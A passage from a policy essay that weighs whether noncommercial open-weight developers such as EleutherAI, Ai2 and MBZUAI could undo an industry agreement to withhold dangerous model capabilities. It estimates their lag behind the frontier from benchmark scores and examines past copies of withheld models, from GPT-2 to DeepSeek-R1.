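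Market share and liability mostly stop mattering for these developers. This partly helps an agreement, since a nonprofit has no sales to lose by going slowly. But reputation and mission can turn from reasons for caution into reasons to release. A nonprofit laboratory earns its standing from work that others can use, so it loses some of that standing when it withholds a model. Askell and colleagues think motives other than profit "rarely push against" responsible development. That is plausible for a company whose staff care about public welfare, but less so for an organisation set up to publish models.

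Companies' restraint could make a release more attractive to an outsider. If companies stopped publishing weights, a nonprofit's model might become the best one available to researchers, and many of these organisations want to fill that kind of gap. Scientific reputation may be an easier incentive to change, since researchers could start to admire colleagues who hold back dangerous models.

### The case for releasing anyway

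The extra two points in that example represent a serious belief about safety, without which EleutherAI would not exist. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told a US Senate forum that its founders felt withholding technologies like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stifled research into their capabilities, limitations and biases. The founders responded by training similar open models.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, written when GPT-3 was still the model to match, argues that some important safety research, especially on models' internal workings, needs access to the weights. It says researchers should do that work before models become truly dangerous, and that GPT-3 had shown that models of its size were not. It also argues that withholding a model would achieve little, because more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and showed how simple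 the method was. Well-funded groups could then copy the method, and EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It considered trying to keep the technology from them futile, and concluded that society should study it openly.

EleutherAI's mission statement now says the future of AI shouldn't be left to the employees of a handful of companies that develop it for profit. Nathan Lambert, the former Olmo post-training lead, similarly argues in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that a diverse set of open models is crucial to reducing the concentration of power and avoiding "myopia in studying frontier safety". He believes that neutral scientists used to help society understand new technologies, and that this is being lost as more research is kept secret. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* compares AI safety with medicine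 and aviation, which improved because outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

On this view, an agreement among leading companies could itself be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues warned in 2013 that their principle could strengthen groups that were already powerful. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if any one boss can walk away. They left this objection out of the 2016 version.

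Withholding a model could also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey argues that a state agency or a criminal group may find another route to a withheld capability, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software may not. In Commey's simulations of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing weights with safeguards was the best policy in 44%, giving defenders early access before a release in 31%, and keeping the model under control in 18%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share in which control was best rose to 32%.

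### How well each side holds up

The most basic objection to applying the curse here is that it assumes the release is harmful. When a release is beneficial, independence helps, because one developer can release what the others are too cautious to release. The effect of independence therefore depends on the mix of good and bad releases. Suppose 19 out of 20 releases each do one unit of good and the other is harmful, and ten developers judge each release independently, as before. Letting them decide independently is still better than releasing nothing, unless the harmful release does more than about 29 units of damage. Few ordinary misuses of a language model would be that bad, but helping to start a pandemic could be far worse.

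History gives some support to the optimists. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a sensible way to reconcile the two views. Institutions usually catch individual mistakes, as drug trials do when a researcher is too hopeful about a molecule. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where they don't, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

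The unilateralist's curse is milder when someone can undo a mistake, but it is safer to assume that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Even Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open weights, accepts that developers cannot control them once released. Better defences can reduce the damage later, but they take time to build.

EleutherAI's claim that withholding is futile amounts to saying that L is short, and sometimes it will be. But if every open developer releases because it expects the others to, their own decisions make L short. The claim about the worst 1% of bad actors is reasonable for state-run disinformation, but wrong for a model whose main danger is helping amateurs do what only experts could do before. Amateurs have few other ways to get that help, so a release gives them nearly all of it.

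The research argument is harder to settle. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay by a writer mainly worried about AI takeover, estimates that open models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The writer still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they would help outside safety research and raise public awareness of AI. The writer's view changes for more capable models, such as those that could speed up AI research by about half. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with ones with about 8 to 32 billion parameters. The writer answered that some do use 70-billion-parameter models. If the commenter is broadly right, an agreement could exempt smaller models and keep most of the research benefit.

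Concentrated power is a good reason to involve more people in these decisions, but a developer that releases a model on its own doesn't involve them. If EleutherAI published a dangerous model, its 15 full- and part-time staff would be deciding for everyone, just as a company's employees do. Developers also disagree partly about values rather than facts. Two of them could agree on the chance of a cyberattack and still differ on how much risk to accept to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Neither would be making the kind of error that Bostrom and colleagues model, and pooling evidence would not resolve their disagreement.

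The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because advocates of openness also accept limits. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert opposes general bans and notes that earlier alarms, including the one over GPT-2 in 2019, passed. But he also calls open models' lag of 6 to 18 months behind closed ones "a total blessing", and accepts that cyberattacks could make releases above some level of capability "morally grey".

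A noncommercial model that only matches weights already online adds little danger, even if its developer misjudges the risk. The curse matters for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. Such a model may come soon, since Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in August 2026 that the industry expected open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A noncommercial developer could undo an agreement by releasing that model only if it trailed the signatories by less than the length of their pledge and no other open developer released one first.

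## Measurements of how far noncommercial models trail the frontier

When MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, its largest model was roughly seven to ten months behind the best closed models. Olmo 3.1 and Apertus were each about a year and a half behind when they came out. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that one state-funded institute could undo more than half the effect of a two-year agreement to hold back some ability. That could happen only if the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models joined the agreement. Until they do, people who want a powerful free model have better choices than K2 Horizon.

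### How K2 Horizon compares with other models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of about ten tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on launch day, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to the result reposted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 a day earlier, placing third behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, so K2 Horizon was at least 15 points behind the leaders.

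Some Chinese open-weight models were also ahead of it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 57 in July, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The software developer Simon Willison describes a chart from Artificial Analysis in which DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 50 and costs about three cents per test task.

IFM published its own comparison, covering 18 tests and seven rival models. It took the rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and otherwise ran the tests itself. Ten of the 18 tests made up version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published their weights in June, so it is possible to check IFM's numbers. One of the ten, a test of office work called GDPval, uses Elo ratings like those in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction with (Elo − 500) / 2000. For K2 Horizon, the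 weighted sum begins with the three heaviest tests:

0.20 × 47.1 + 0.16 × 70.2 + 0.14 × 34.0 + … ≈ 47.8

This is within a point of the 47 that Artificial Analysis reported, so IFM's scores on those ten tests look sound. Its scores on the other eight have not been independently checked. The table applies the same weights to some of the rivals, using the scores that IFM listed. Terminal-Bench contains tasks done at a computer's command line, and Toolathlon contains longer jobs that involve several software tools. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, and CritPt contains research problems in physics. The index includes all of these tests except Toolathlon.

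| Model | Weighted score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Toolathlon | Humanity's Last Exam | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 47.8 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 32.0 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, open-weight) | 38.1 | 53.9 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 44.9 | 65.2 | 53.7 | 39.0 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | 52.4 | 77.9 | 59.9 | 41.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI, closed) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 64.8 | 38.5 | 22.9 |
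| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI, closed) | 52.1 | 80.9 | 67.5 | 39.5 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, closed) | 54.9 | 80.5 | 71.6 | 41.3 | 16.9 |

IFM's comparison makes K2 Horizon look somewhat better because IFM left out Kimi K3 and the two Claude models that led the index that week, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Even so, K2 Horizon beat a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model and came close to paid closed models.

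How far K2 Horizon trails the frontier depends on the skill. It scored slightly above GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon, but got less than half of Terra's score on CritPt. *K2-Horizon* identifies expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main weakness. If misuse followed the same pattern, the model would be closer to the frontier in hacking than in the expert science needed for a biological weapon. That is a guess, since MBZUAI's safety tests did not cover biological and chemical weapons.

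The smaller K2 Horizon models have similarly mixed results. The 36-billion-parameter version uses only 4 billion parameters per token, and IFM gives instructions for running it on two Nvidia H200 chips. It scored 58.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, ahead of Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 44.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Alibaba model led 84.1 to 80.8.

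### Why the same model has three scores

K2 Horizon's score fell from 47 to 31 in under two months, although its weights did not change. LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed it at 37.8 on 6 September, three days after launch, and Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed it at 31 by late October. Olmo 3.1 Think's score similarly fell from 13.9 in June, according to LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, to 7.1 in August, according to Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*.

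The most likely explanation is that Artificial Analysis kept making the index harder. As models improve, it replaces tests that most of them pass with ones that they fail. For example, it has removed the graduate-level science questions that contributed about 5 of K2 Horizon's original 47 points. The current version 5 gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and uses only the harder problems from a revised CritPt. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so he stores them separately.

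K2 Horizon's 31 and Muse Spark's 62 come from different exams, so they do not show that the gap doubled. It is fairer to compare K2 Horizon with the other large open-weight models on the same page, which anyone can download. It scored well above their median of 18.

### What MBZUAI had published, and when

MBZUAI said at the launch that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and method. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported the same and added that the release included intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

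KIberblick, a German-language AI site, checked the links the next day and reported in *K2 Horizon* (2026) that only the weights were available for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The links to the two training datasets returned an access error, and neither dataset was among the 17 that IFM had made public. The model's page said that its data, code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released", while the page for the 7-billion-parameter model described its own as already public.

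IFM had mostly caught up by November. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. IFM still has not released the data from the later training stages as files, but it has published the programs that produced the data and says that others can use them to regenerate it.

For some weeks, K2 Horizon's largest model was described as fully open but was only open-weight. This matters little to most users, but it shows that a developer can decide whether to release the weights separately from whether to release the data and code. After releasing the weights, MBZUAI could still have kept the data and code private if someone had given it a good reason.

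### Training compute is a poor guide to capability

K2 Horizon did not take an unusual amount of computing power. Its largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion in a middle stage. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B* gives 26.67 billion active parameters, because it includes the parts of the network that convert tokens to numbers and back. That would raise the estimate to 2.7 × 10^24. Training on worked examples at the end used about 330 billion tokens, which adds only 2%. On any of these counts, the run was around a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the California and New York laws start to apply.

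The table compares this with other models, including Falcon 180B for historical context. TII released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and it was then one of the largest open models. The Apertus score comes from CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* and is for the 2025 model, not Apertus v1.5, which came out in July 2026. Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. The listings for Apertus and Olmo don't include a version number, but their dates and tests are consistent with version 4.0.

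| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Intelligence Index | Probable index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | No score | |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | By April 2026 | Not published | 60 | 4.0 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 47 | 4.1 |
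| Muse Spark 1.3 (closed) | September 2026 | Not published | 62 | 4.1 |

Apertus used more than twice as much compute as K2 Horizon and scored far lower. Part of that gap could come from the different index versions, but there is also a gap on GPQA Diamond, which does not depend on the index. Apertus got about 30% of the questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Olmo 3.1 Think got 59%, K2 Horizon 87% and Claude Sonnet 5 91%.

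The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, which answers directly, while the other three reason at length first. But K2 Horizon used less compute than Falcon 180B did three years earlier, so better data and methods must explain most of the improvement. *K2-Horizon* describes about 10 trillion tokens of AI-written training text and practice in carrying out tasks as an agent.

K2 Horizon suggests that noncommercial developers can improve a great deal without more computing power, even though they have less than the leading companies. Olmo's main run cost about $2.75 million for 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and at that rate K2 Horizon's would have cost around $6 million. The true figure may be higher, since mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently and the team discarded parts of the run after training became unstable, but many universities and foundations could still afford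 it.

### Turning points into months

For an agreement, the useful measure of lag is time. If the best models gain points at a steady rate, a gap in scores converts easily:

lag in months ≈ (best score − model's score) / points gained per month

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best closed model scored 35 in April 2025 and 60 in April 2026, a gain of about 2.1 points a month. At that rate, K2 Horizon's 15-point gap to Muse Spark equals about seven months. K2 Horizon trails the frontier by at least that much, because the two Claude models scored higher than Muse Spark.

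The lag can also be estimated from when closed models first reached K2 Horizon's score of 47. Rising 2.1 points a month from 35, they would have passed 47 around October 2025, ten months before K2 Horizon appeared. This method compares a score from version 4.1 with a trend from version 4.0. If 4.1 is harder, a 47 on it corresponds to a higher score on 4.0, and the true lag is shorter. Seven to ten months is a reasonable range for the lag.

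Olmo 3.1 Think's score of 13.9 corresponds to about June 2024 and Apertus's 7.7 to about March 2024, so each model was about a year and a half behind at its release. These dates are much less certain because they extend the trend back well beyond the data. It is more certain that both models scored below the best open-weight model of April 2025, which scored 22. A model also falls another month behind every month until its developer replaces it. Ai2 has not released a successor to Olmo 3, so by December 2026 Olmo was perhaps two and a half years behind.

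The conversion works badly for weak models. A model that nearly succeeds at a task gets the same zero as one that can't begin it, so the index can't register months of progress at the bottom of the scale. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, scored zero on three of the ten tests that LLMBase lists.

The index may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. In April 2026 the best open model scored 54 points, which the formula converts to a lag of three months behind GPT-5.5, while Lambert estimates that open models trail by 6 to 18 months. Developers know which public tests people will use to judge their models and can train for similar tasks, so a model may do better on an index than in unfamiliar work. Closed models benefit from this too, but a developer with less money has more reason to concentrate on what the index measures. The formula also counts from the day a company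 releases a model, whereas a pledge to hold a model back would start earlier.

It is also unclear whether K2 Horizon's lag is typical even of MBZUAI. The institute gained 30 points in about nine months, or more than three a month, which is faster than the frontier moved. At that pace MBZUAI would catch up within a couple of years, but one jump between two models is too little evidence for such a forecast, and a laboratory that starts far behind can copy what others have already worked out.

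Even rough numbers help identify who needs to join an agreement. If all the companies, including Chinese ones, pledged to hold back an ability for 18 months but MBZUAI stayed out, the agreement would delay a public release by at most seven to ten months. If MBZUAI joined and the best outsiders were like Olmo and Apertus, the delay could last nearly the full 18 months. Marin's new 535-billion-parameter model might shorten that delay, since its pre-training used about as much compute as K2 Horizon's.

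### Whether models this far behind matter

The argument for ignoring noncommercial developers is that someone who wants to do harm with an open model will choose the best one they can run. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than K2 Horizon and was cheap to use, so K2 Horizon gave such a person little that they didn't already have. Olmo and Apertus gave them even less. On this view, negotiators should spend their time on the few companies that make the leading models, and can ignore a university consortium that is 18 months behind.

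Nathan Lambert wrote in June 2026 that fully open post-training was further behind than ever, which supports this view. The skills taught in post-training, such as using tools and working through long tasks, now account for much of the difference between models. Lambert was writing before K2 Horizon came out, and IFM has since published its reinforcement learning software and a detailed account of how it trained separate versions of the model for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, then merged them. This narrows the gap in publicly available post-training methods, but company models such as GLM-5.2 still score higher.

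Usage figures also suggest that these models have little influence so far. KIberblick found between 151 and 220 downloads for each K2 Horizon model on the day after release. MBZUAI had named four cloud companies that would offer access, but Artificial Analysis found only one provider in October. Opper, which passes users' requests to hundreds of models, could not send them to Olmo 3.1 Think. At least one company, Infomaniak of Switzerland, sells access to Apertus 1.5, according to modelcompare.dev's *Apertus v1.5 70B*.

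One day of downloads is a poor measure of a model's lasting popularity, which is itself a poor measure of risk. A single capable and malicious user could do great damage with a model that has only 200 users. Low usage is better evidence about benefits, because the public loses less from a delayed release if few people use the model. Research may be an exception, since a few laboratories could learn a lot from a model that hardly anyone else downloads.

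The argument from better alternatives is correct at present, but it depends on those alternatives staying available. Under an agreement that included the Chinese companies, there would be no such alternatives for new abilities, and a noncommercial model could become the best one anyone could download. Noncommercial developers would therefore matter most if such an agreement succeeded, but they would probably also fall further behind. IFM, for instance, took the dimensions of three K2 Horizon models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and followed DeepSeek's design for its mixtures of experts. It could keep using what is already public, but would have to do more of the later work itself.

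Lag also matters less if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a company releases a more capable one. Every developer whose models keep improving will eventually reach such a level, and lag only determines when. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US Commerce Department forced offline, topped the Intelligence Index in June 2026. A noncommercial model with the same lag as K2 Horizon would match Fable 5's score between January and April 2027. It might not match Fable 5's hacking ability, but its score would be a good reason to test that ability before release.

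Defences could change this by raising the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. If software companies use the best models to repair their products, a model that could have broken into them in June may fail the following spring. The lag gives defenders time to make those repairs. It helps much less with biology, where better defences such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders can take years.

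The cost of a given ability also falls quickly, so more developers and users can afford it. Kimi K2.6 was among the three best open-weight models at the end of April 2026. On the chart that Willison describes, it cost about ten times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which came out three months later and scored at least as well. That comparison covers the price of using a model, but K2 Horizon suggests that training costs are falling too. A developer with $6 million can now build a model that would have been near the frontier a year earlier.

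Falling costs also weaken the idea that an agreement can safely exempt small developers permanently, because an exemption based on budget or compute would cover more capable models each year. An exemption based on tested abilities would avoid this, but somebody would have to pay for the tests.

A general index can also miss specialised models entirely. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, trains its Evo models on DNA sequences. They can't write an email or fix a program, so they aren't on the Intelligence Index. Yet scientists at the institute and Stanford have used them to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. Such viruses don't infect people and could become useful medicines. But in a narrow field like this, a nonprofit can be at the frontier, and its distance from GPT or Claude doesn't indicate what its model can do.

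## What published data and training recipes let others rebuild

How far outsiders trail the leading companies depends partly on what other developers have published. If a developer keeps a dangerous model's weights private but publishes its data, code and settings, other people can train their own copy. They need computing power, skill and time, so withholding the weights delays them, but for a model like Olmo 3 the published recipe could shorten that delay by up to nine months. Recipes probably help most with post-training, where the final runs are cheap and most of the money goes into finding out what works.

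### What a follower still needs

A good recipe includes a record of what failed, as well as the data mixture and settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, is a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models. Without such records, each new team trying to rebuild a withheld model has to repeat the same failed experiments.

A developer following a published recipe must still find chips and engineers to keep them running, then wait for training to finish. Even careful records have gaps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on Ai2's software for mixture-of-experts models, notes that its experiments differ in which settings and raw logs are still available.

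A published recipe lets outsiders catch up sooner, which shortens the delay an agreement can create. A pledge that covers only weights does not prevent this, and that matters most for developers that publish everything. Marin publishes as it trains, so it would have to decide before a run began what to keep private.

### How much of the work a recipe saves

Ai2's *Open by design* (May 2026) said that exploratory work made up 82% of a training effort "in some cases", and argued that sharing this work lets other laboratories avoid repeating costly experiments. The figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which added up the computing time behind Olmo 3. Ai2 used 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 1.49 million went into the final runs and 6.85 million into failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons of data mixtures.

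A follower who inherited all the results of that exploration would pay only the remaining 18%:

1 / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 5.6

At $2 per chip-hour, the follower's computing bill would fall by a factor of about 5.6, from $16.7 million to $3.0 million. On a cluster of 1,024 chips, the work would take about 60 days instead of 339.

The possible saving varies a great deal between stages:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total chip-hours | Final runs | Exploratory share | Largest possible saving |
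|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% | 3.2 times |
| Short later stages and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 times |
| Imitating worked examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 times |
| Learning from better and worse answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% | 12 times |

Post-training is also cheap in absolute terms. Repeating the final post-training runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think from its published base model would take about 115,000 chip-hours and cost about $230,000. If a developer withheld a post-trained model but published its recipe, and a suitable base model was already online, many organisations could afford to reproduce it.

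The figure of 5.6 is an upper bound on the saving in training compute. A team with the recipe still has to adapt the code to its own machines and will have failed runs of its own. A team without it wouldn't need to repeat all of Ai2's experiments, since it could skip some and find the answers to others in existing papers. Copying the recipe exactly also produces only another Olmo 3, so a team that wants a different ability has to run further experiments.

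In the other direction, the 82% excludes another 4.9 million hours that Ai2 spent, on a different type of chip, generating artificial training data. The whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, of which the final runs used 1.95, so a follower who also downloaded the data could cut energy use by a factor of up to 6.3.

Other estimates suggest that Olmo 3 is not unusual. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI, who estimated from financial disclosures that final runs took 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies. At those shares, a recipe would cut the computing needed by a factor of at most about 4 to 10. But an earlier study of Ai2's models, which concentrated on pre-training, put exploration at about 50% of computing, which would limit the reduction to a factor of about 2. Recipes have become more valuable as training has gained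 more stages.

### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to a statement quoted in fast.ai's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI published a paper about the model but kept the training code and data private.

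Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, announced that June that he had built a copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that the work took 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus computing time donated by Google. He planned to release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

His copy was much weaker than the original. *Addendum* compares how well the two models predict text, with lower scores being better. GPT-2 scored 18.67 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and his model scored 43.79. On passages with a missing final word, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he attributed the gap to differences in his settings and training setup. He had to guess several details that OpenAI's paper didn't specify, including the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each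 batch of text.

Leahy decided not to release the model after discussing it with critics. He thought someone could build a better copy from it, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution. He also called the decision mostly symbolic. The case shows that public discussion can change an independent developer's mind, but the model he withheld was of little use to anyone.

A copy from Brown University came much closer to GPT-2 in August 2019. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that it scored similarly to GPT-2 on most datasets. The two master's students who built it had no previous experience with language models, and the cloud computing would have cost about $50,000. They released the weights, arguing that many other people could build a similar model and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

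Unlike Leahy, the Brown team had a working recipe for a similar model. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 had published Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news, and the Brown team adapted its code and barely changed its settings. Both teams were copying the same model from the same paper, so this comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on recipes. But the teams also differed in skill and data, so Grover may not explain the whole gap.

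OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, but the Brown copy had already cut the effective delay to about six months. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024 the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class had fallen to about $20, which is 2,500 times less than the Brown team's estimate.

### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Alpaca

GPT-3 was much harder to copy because it was much bigger. OpenAI described it in May 2020 but kept the weights private. EleutherAI assembled its own training dataset, the Pile, and released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, that June. Both models relied on donated computing time.

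GPT-J performed about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but the main model in the GPT-3 paper had 175 billion parameters and took roughly 20 times as much compute as GPT-J. The first models of that size with downloadable weights came two years after the paper, when Meta began giving researchers OPT-175B in May 2022 and the volunteers behind BLOOM released theirs in July. Although the method was simple, withholding the weights kept the full-sized model from most people for a long time, which counts against EleutherAI's claim that publishing the paper did more than 99% of the damage.

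Alpaca, a Stanford model from March 2023, was far cheaper because its developers started with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, instead of training one from scratch. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have its model text-davinci-003 write 52,000 sample instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 training LLaMA on them. In the Stanford team's own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003, released less than four months earlier, won 89.

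That result overstated Alpaca's ability. Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) found that models trained this way picked up a stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

Alpaca is also a small, direct example of how a published recipe lets others build a similar model when the weights are withheld. Stanford published the data and code at once but held back the weights while it asked Meta for permission to release them. Within days, an outside developer had used the data and code to train a similar model, Alpaca-LoRA, in hours on a single consumer graphics card.

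### Tülu 3 and rewards that a program can check

Ai2's most influential recipe may be the one for Tülu 3, a family of models from November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the models from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published everything they did, including their data, their code and the methods that hadn't worked. Their paper, *Tülu 3*, also gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name.

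In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, such as a maths question, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the kinds of responses that led to correct answers more likely. In simplified form, training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Drift measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The penalty helps keep the model from losing other skills while it learns to pass the checks.

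The method is cheap because it doesn't need people or a second AI model to judge each answer, but it works only on tasks with checkable results. A program can check whether an attack on a test server succeeded, but not whether a new pathogen would spread, so a published RLVR recipe would probably transfer more easily to hacking than to biology.

On the team's 12 tests, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2, compared with 69.6 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini, then only four months old, and 75.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 80.7, just behind GPT-4o's 81.6. The RLVR stage of training raised this version's score on a set of competition maths problems from 59.9 to 67.3. These results depended on Meta having published the base models that the recipe starts from.

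Other developers adopted the recipe quickly. *SmolTulu* (2024) applied RLVR to a small model a month later, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Lambert, lists Ai2's OLMo 2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM among the models that used the wider recipe. In March 2025, The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs* reported that OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is also public, outperformed GPT-4o mini. It took about eight months from GPT-4o mini's release for a fully open model to match it, twice as long as for a model built on Meta's weights. Papers such as *DéjàQ* (2026) still cite Tülu 3 when they define RLVR.

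Tülu 3's influence on the leading companies is less clear. OpenAI had previewed o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, two months before Tülu 3 came out. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, two months after Tülu 3, but it had been publishing on reinforcement learning for maths since early 2024. *SmolTulu* also traces the idea of learning from checkable answers back to 2022. Lambert admits in Interconnects that Ai2 was "too slow to react to reasoning models", even though it had been doing similar work. Ai2 named the method and published a recipe for it, which probably helped outsiders more than it helped OpenAI or DeepSeek.

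### Copies of reasoning models

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 but not its training data or full settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys researchers' attempts to reproduce the model without that information.

In most attempts to copy R1 by imitation, researchers collected maths and coding problems, had R1 solve them, kept the solutions that passed a check, and trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on the results. DeepSeek had made smaller "distilled" models in much the same way, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Two copies of that size, Light-R1 and AM, scored 73.0% and 72.7%. Another, LIMO, reached 57.1% with only 817 training examples.

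These copies matched R1's smaller offshoots, while the full R1 scored about 80%. Smaller copies often did worse. The 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's. The two were closer on an easier maths test, where the survey gives them 90.6% and 92.8%. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1's results as competitive with R1, which is fair for the easier test but not for AIME 2024.

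Developers that published all their training data took longer to match the first reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 scored about 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 59% in December 2025, and K2 Horizon scored 87% in September 2026. A noncommercial developer had passed o1 on this test within two years, but by then the leading companies had moved far ahead.

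| What the developer kept private | Copy | Time to copy | Computing cost | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | Leahy's model | 4 months | €600–800, plus donated chips | No |
| Full GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | About $50,000 | Nearly |
| GPT-3 | GPT-Neo | 10 months | Donated chips | No |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J | 13 months | Donated chips | Only a smaller version |
| text-davinci-003 | Alpaca | Under 4 months | Under $600 | In style more than knowledge |
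| Alpaca's weights | Alpaca-LoRA | Days | Hours on one graphics card | Roughly |
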